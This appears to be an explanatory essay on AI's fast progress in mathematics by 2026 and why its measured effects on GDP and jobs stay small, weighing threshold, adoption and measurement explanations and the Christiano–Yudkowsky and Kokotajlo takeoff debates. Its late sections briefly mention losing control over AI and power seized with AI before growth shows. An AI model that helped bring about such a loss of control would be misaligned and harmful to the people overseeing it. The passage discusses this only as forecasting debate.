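AI passed expert level in mathematics faster than almost anyone predicted. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had expected the best model to solve 32% of the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026. Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models had reached 94% by September. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on the hardest group of problems. AI had progressed less in other fields. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

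Models then moved from test questions to problems that mathematicians had not solved. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, explains in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. An employer would dismiss someone who succeeded that rarely at ordinary work, but a mathematician can discard the failures and keep the proofs.

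In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem about the limits of quantum computers. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, an article in The Quantum Insider, reports that the company's system found the proof on the third day of a run. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published the same month, reports that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to translate the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

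On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. A version of 76,000 lines followed within a week. Alpöge guided the approach at first, so the proof was the work of a centaur, a human and an AI working together, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

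Mathematics resembles chess more than most paid work does. A nearly complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not settle the question, so a small gain in ability could make the difference between no result and a famous one. With the proof checker Lean, some answers also take very little effort to check, and AI can make thousands of attempts without harming anyone. Few employers have tasks with all these features. A few celebrated proofs also don't show how often AI succeeds at research, because failures attract much less attention.

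Checking has become the bottleneck when proofs aren't written in Lean. Fewer than half of OpenAI's manuscripts included code that a computer could check, and the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Submissions have also risen sharply at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its two previous editions drew about 800 each, but by November 2026 the public list for the 2027 conference had 1,665, despite a new limit of five per author. AI is the most likely cause, though the new rules may have changed who submits.

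STOC's programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Every submission now needs a video of an author explaining the work. A long list of theorems also no longer shows hiring committees that a candidate understands them. In *How Will We Judge?*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, and test how well the candidate understands them.

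## What small economic effects so far can and cannot show

In late 2026, AI's clearest effect on the US economy came from building data centres. Its effect on productivity and total employment was still too small to separate from ordinary variation. The economic-impact objection concerns this second kind of effect, what people produce by using AI. Buying chips adds to investment whether or not the chips turn out to be useful.

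### Building AI and using it

US output grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. Business investment grew at a rate of 12.7%, the fastest since 2020, and investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4% (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026), the economist Dean Baker attributes the growth in investment almost entirely to AI. He also credits AI with much of the growth in consumer spending, because the boom raised share prices and shareholders spent some of their gains.

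GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports, and American companies import most of their AI equipment. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn compared investment in computers and software with imports of computers, parts and chips. He found that the investment added about as much to third-quarter growth as the imports subtracted. His comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which has to happen on site.

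Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate how large the economy would be if nobody had built the data centres. He found that the building boom alone had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Together with the stock market boom that accompanied it, it had raised GDP by 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman thinks AI has also begun to raise productivity, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves any such gains out of the estimate. In the model, an end to the boom and a fall in share prices would have roughly the same effects in reverse.

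EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports a figure that looks far higher, from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. Slok estimates how much of recent growth came from AI investment, and he may not have subtracted imports. Furman compares the whole economy with what it would have been without the boom, and allows for both imports and higher interest rates. Neither measured the effects of AI once it is running.

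The boom has also taken resources from other industries. Home building shrank at a rate of 3.3% in the third quarter. Baker reports that construction of business premises other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that firms in some places can't find builders. Computer prices, which used to fall, rose at a rate of 13.1%. For house builders, AI's economic effects may already be large.

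### Productivity and jobs

US productivity, or output per hour worked, rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but only 0.3% in manufacturing. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) notes that the official release gave no causes. Over the year to that quarter, productivity rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. An annual rate of 3.6% means growth of about 0.9% within the quarter, so the previous three quarters together added only about 1.2%. Because quarterly growth varies this much, one good quarter is very weak evidence about AI's effects.

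We shouldn't expect AI to stand out in these figures yet. Korinek and colleagues estimated that in mid-2026 people used AI for 1.4% of all work. If AI raised productivity on that work by 35%, their formula gives a total gain of about 0.25%, built up over several years. If it raised productivity by 123%, as in their extreme scenario, the total gain would still be only 0.7%. We can therefore learn almost nothing from total productivity about how good AI is at the work people give it, because the total mainly reflects how little work they give it.

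Other counts of AI use are higher. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, though this probably includes tasks in which it helps only a little. If AI raised productivity by 35% on all of these tasks, total productivity would be about 1% higher, which an economist might just be able to detect over a few years.

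Federal Reserve economists found similarly small effects on employment. Todd, who expects AI to transform the economy, agreed in October 2026 that it had not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. AI has had large effects on translators and freelance writers, but those groups are too small to noticeably change the national totals.

Total employment is also a late indicator. Employers slow hiring before they begin dismissals, so young people in occupations exposed to AI should be affected first. A fall in their hiring would be weak evidence by itself, because high interest rates and a poor year for technology firms also reduce hiring. A fair test would compare their employment with that of older colleagues in the same occupation and of young people in jobs that AI can't do.

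### Revenue came before expert performance

AI companies' revenue has not been small. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they passed $100 billion in July.

That is still only about 0.1% of the world economy, and at most 1% of what knowledge workers earn. But the gap is far smaller than the factor of ten thousand Patel estimated in December 2025, and it is now much harder to argue that customers see little value in the models.

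The revenue also counts against the strong form of the threshold argument, in which a system worse than an expert is worth almost nothing. In mid-2026 the best public model could complete only about one in six Remote Labor Index projects to a client's standard, but customers were already paying the two companies at a rate of $100 billion a year. Much of that money must have bought help from systems that could not have replaced the person using them.

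A weaker form of the argument could still be right. Most of the revenue may have come from coding and a few other kinds of work in which AI had already reached or nearly reached professional level. Checking this would require revenue figures broken down by task. The weaker form also allows AI to have substantial value below the threshold, as long as its value rises much faster once AI passes it.

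### Five explanations for small effects

According to the threshold argument, the effects are small because AI is not yet as good as professionals at most paid work. If so, employers should start spending less on people in an occupation, or getting much more work out of them, within a few years of AI passing professionals there. Occupations in which AI still fails should change little, even if it scores highly elsewhere.

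A second explanation is that people and organisations change slowly. Its best-known defenders are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology". They don't base their view on AI being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that readers who had come to agree with them out of disappointment with GPT-5 might have misunderstood their view.

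This explanation has some historical support. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* describes 2018 research by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Steam power took nearly 50 years to show up in American productivity figures. Productivity grew by less than 1.5% a year for 25 years after the arrival of the electric motor and the petrol engine, and then its growth rate doubled for a decade from 1915. The arrival of computers was also followed by about 25 years of slow productivity growth, then ten years of fast growth from 1995.

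Brynjolfsson and his co-authors attribute part of this pattern to a measurement error they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 employees and sales of 100. It moves ten of them from their usual work to redesigning the business around AI. Sales fall to 90, and measured productivity falls by 10%, because statisticians don't count a better way of working as an investment. When the ten return, sales rise to 115. The statistics now show a jump of 28%, although the firm is only 15% better off than before the redesign. Measured growth is too low at first and too high later, which produces a J shape on a graph.

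The three economists estimated that this error may already have hidden output worth 0.55% in 2017, when companies were spending far less on AI. The historical cases are less convincing as evidence about adoption because the technologies kept improving. For example, farmers who waited until the 1930s to buy a tractor did so partly to get a better one.

The two explanations differ most clearly over what would happen if AI stopped improving tomorrow. If slow adoption is limiting AI's economic effects, productivity gains would keep growing for years as firms reorganised around existing models, and the firms that had spent most on reorganising would gain first. If AI's abilities are the limit, the gains would soon level off.

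The third explanation is that the tasks that still need people are bottlenecks that hold back output. If so, AI's work should become cheaper while the remaining human work becomes scarcer and better paid. For example, a hospital that could get all its paperwork done for free would compete harder for nurses. If pay fell across all tasks, including those AI can't do, that would be evidence against this explanation.

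Fourth, some of AI's output may be missing from the statistics. GDP values things at what people pay for them, so a free answer from a chatbot adds nothing, and using a free translation instead of a paid one lowers GDP. If this explanation is right, surveys that ask how much money people would want in return for giving up AI should show large and growing benefits, even if official output never surges. But it can't account for the employment record, because if AI were doing a great deal of uncounted work in place of paid workers, their jobs would be disappearing.

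The last explanation, suspected by Yao and Sutskever, is that test scores overstate how useful the models are. If so, results on real projects should lag behind rising scores on tidy test questions, as they did in 2025. But the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real projects, then rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, so a gap between tests and projects can't be the whole explanation. The gap may persist in work that requires inside knowledge of an organisation, since none of the newest models met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff.

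More than one of these explanations can be true, and some overlap. A firm may adopt AI slowly because the AI makes too many mistakes, which is why Patel treats slow adoption as evidence of weak models. The best way to separate the effects of weak models and slow organisations is to look at customers who can switch immediately, such as freelancers' clients. They cut their orders by about a fifth in ChatGPT's first year, so slow organisations probably account for part of the delay elsewhere.

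### An illustration with Bayes' rule

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much small economic effects should change our minds, once we say how likely they would be under each view of AI. We compare three views, which we start by treating as equally probable. The figures in the third column are invented for illustration.

| View | Before | Chance of small effects by now | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
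| Effects track capability smoothly | 33% | 0.20 | 10% |
| Effects wait for a threshold | 33% | 0.90 | 44% |
| Effects stay limited | 33% | 0.95 | 46% |

The last column shows each chance divided by the sum of all three, 2.05. The probability of the first view drops from one in three to one in ten. The other two probabilities rise and stay almost equal, because what happened was likely under both views.

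The objector is therefore right to treat small effects as evidence. They count against the prediction that AI's value would rise in step with its test scores. But they hardly help to decide whether a boom is still coming or will never come, which is what most people arguing about AI and the economy want to know.

The result for the first view depends heavily on the 0.20 probability it gives to small effects. Someone who thinks that AI's effects track its capability, but that firms take years to adopt anything, would not be surprised by small effects in 2026. If we raise the figure to 0.60, the first view keeps a probability of about a quarter. Changing this figure does not affect the odds between the other two views, which stay at 0.90 to 0.95.

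Another year of ordinary GDP growth wouldn't help much in deciding between the two views, because it would be likely on both as long as AI remained below expert level at most work. The odds would change quickly only after an event that is much more likely on one view than on the other.

### What would count against the threshold argument

Critics can fairly object that defenders of the threshold argument can explain any disappointing statistic by saying AI has not reached the threshold yet. Because the argument is compatible with any record of small effects, such a record doesn't support it.

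GPT-5.2 was ahead of professionals on GDPval by December 2025. Anyone who had named that test in advance as the threshold for large economic effects should now be looking for large changes in the 44 occupations it covers. No large change in total employment has followed. A defender of the argument can correctly reply that GDPval covers only part of each job, but she should have said so before the result came in.

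The remedy is to name the occupation, the test and the deadline beforehand. Several observations would then count against the argument:

- AI does nearly all of an occupation's tasks as well as professionals in blind comparisons on real work, costs less and faces no legal barrier, yet three years later the occupation's employment, pay, prices and output have hardly changed.
- AI's value in an occupation rises in proportion to its success rate all the way from poor to superhuman, with no faster stretch near the professional level.
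- AI passes professionals at different kinds of work on dates spread over several decades.
- The whole economy speeds up sharply while AI is still worse than professionals at most tasks.

The first observation would count most against the threshold view. Suppose it had a probability of 0.1 if the threshold view is right, 0.8 if effects stay limited and 0.05 if the smooth view is right. Adding it to the earlier calculation would lower the probability of the threshold view from 44% to about 10%.

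Freelance writers' early losses and the AI companies' revenue already provide some evidence of the second kind, although translators' losses sped up as the machines improved. Nobody has yet observed an occupation for long after AI passed its members at nearly everything they do.

If AI's abilities levelled off just below those of experts, that would neither confirm nor refute the argument. It concerns what happens when AI passes experts, and AI would not have passed them.

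### Christiano and Yudkowsky on advance warning

Researchers worried about the dangers of AI were arguing years before ChatGPT about whether there would be economic warning signs before AI became powerful enough to transform the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicted in 2018 that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the highest rate on record for the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that superhuman AI will probably kill everyone, thought the prediction was plainly wrong.

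In an online debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano expected AI to become gradually more useful in every field until its output was comparable to that of people, which he called the "crossing over point" (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expected growth to pick up fairly quickly around then, because total output is the sum of a slow-growing human part and a fast-growing AI part. But he thought AI would still take about a year, not weeks, to double its impact. Well before anything catastrophic, he expected AI revenue to reach trillions of dollars and thought a year of 10% world growth was very likely.

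Christiano's main reason was competition. He argued that before anyone can build an extremely powerful system, somebody can build a slightly worse one and make a great deal of money from it. Yudkowsky replied that a slightly worse system may have much smaller effects. He said that no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and that chimpanzees have most of a human's brain but less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. He also compared AI to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each neutron releases 0.999 new ones on average, but grows until something stops it if each releases 1.001.

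His other reason was regulation. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when approval takes years, and cheap robot builders are no use where building houses is illegal. He thought AI would transform society only when it could get around such obstacles, a point he called the "social-transformation threshold". He therefore expected GDP to "stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly".

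Yudkowsky's position is more extreme than the threshold argument, but both allow for years of small effects followed by an abrupt change. His threshold is much higher than the level of a skilled professional, so an AI could surpass every accountant and programmer without changing his GDP forecast.

Christiano objected that such a view predicted nothing that anyone could check in time. "You've got to be able to say something in advance," he told Yudkowsky. For his own forecast, he guessed that revenue from Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, might quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have little right to be surprised if coding AI stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. He also doubted that revenue was a fair test, since competition can keep a company's earnings far below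 the value of what it sells.

Doubling every year from $10 million in 2021 gives $320 million in 2026. That was far too low, even if coding tools brought in only 1% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Christiano was right that AI would earn large sums before it transformed the world, but he underestimated how fast revenue would grow. Yudkowsky was right that GDP would stay near its trend, at least until late 2026. Neither result settles the dispute, because Christiano never expected explosive growth this early and Yudkowsky never ruled out large revenues.

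According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance to the fast scenario he was arguing against.

### Smooth growth can also look sudden

Both sides of the economic debate often miss a consequence of Christiano's point about adding two outputs. A reply to the forum post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for people and that its output triples every year. The table shows the arithmetic, with human output fixed at 100.

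| Year | AI's output | Growth in total output over the year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2 | – |
| 2 | 3.7 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 11 | 7% |
| 4 | 33 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 100% |

AI's output grows at the same rate throughout, with no threshold. Yet an economist could easily miss the effect in the first two years, and four years later the economy doubles in twelve months. Growth would meet Nadella's 10% test in year 4, only a year before AI produced as much as all of humanity. A flat record followed by a boom would therefore not prove the threshold argument, since fast growth from a small base produces the same pattern.

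The example also shows that Christiano's prediction depends on how fast AI's output grows. If AI's output triples every year, total output almost exactly doubles in the four years before its first one-year doubling. If AI's output instead grows fivefold every year, total output rises by only about a third in the corresponding four years, so his prediction fails even though AI's output never jumps.

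### Kokotajlo's case against watching GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, went further than either of them in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020). He wrote it partly to answer an early form of the economic-impact objection. People had told him that transformative AI must be more than five years away, because otherwise AI would already be raising world growth a little.

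Kokotajlo cared most about what he called the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both this and faster economic growth, each after its own delay, and he saw no reason to expect the growth first. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might find it worth the price. Governments in a cold war might keep their best systems off the market. Speeding up the world economy also requires designing and testing new products and building factories, which could take longer than seizing power.

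Kokotajlo offered a historical parallel. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output was still on the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not pick up much until about 1850. Anyone watching only world GDP would have missed one of the largest shifts of power in history. He warned against relying too heavily on the comparison, and it has an obvious weakness, since conquest moves wealth around more than it creates it.

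In one of his scenarios, a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for every hour of thought. It matches human experts at many tasks, but hardly anyone can afford to use it, so the economy changes only as the price falls.

Instead of GDP, Kokotajlo proposed tracking small AI disasters that people could learn from, how much the leading systems differ, how alarmed people are, how many projects are close to the leading ones, and how strange the world has become. These are closer to what he cares about, but much harder to measure. In a later review he stood by the article and reported that Christiano remained unconvinced. Christiano had told him that companies could develop AI products quickly enough to deploy them, and speed up growth, in the months or years before much better versions arrived.

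If Kokotajlo is right, flat GDP is poor evidence that AI is weak or harmless, which weakens the economic-impact objection. But his argument doesn't support the claim that a boom follows once AI passes human experts, because in several of his scenarios growth comes late, or after people have lost control.

### What forecasters watched in 2026

By 2026, people who forecast AI progress had largely stopped waiting for GDP to change and were following measures that move sooner, such as revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If AI currently doubles these programmers' speed, and the extra speed doubles every five months, they would work 20 times as fast as they would without AI in about 21 months. Tracking this speedup can give years of warning, but it relies on people's estimates of how fast they would have worked without AI, which are often wrong.

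Revenue ran ahead of most forecasts, including some bold ones. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's figure for that month at around $65 billion. He also reports that, across all the scenario's predictions, events have moved 70–90% as fast as described. AI therefore earned more than the scenario predicted while progressing somewhat more slowly overall, which again suggests that AI can sell without matching experts.

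In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When a chief executive predicted something in six months, six to eighteen months was a good guess. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

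Todd made five formal forecasts in August 2025. Three of the outcomes were within his stated range or on course to be, and in the other two AI improved much faster than he had predicted. He expected models to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Only his revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may prove too high.

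One of his mistakes was not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Under the Elo formula, these rises equal gains of 124 and 141 points, while a rise from 10% to 12% equals a gain of only 36.

"Almost everyone" may be too strong, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 and found the median forecasts mostly good. The median forecast for models' score on FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. They covered a shorter period than many of the forecasts Todd scored, which made them easier to get right.

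Todd and most other forecasters predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. They were right, even though the models turned out better and earned more than they had expected.
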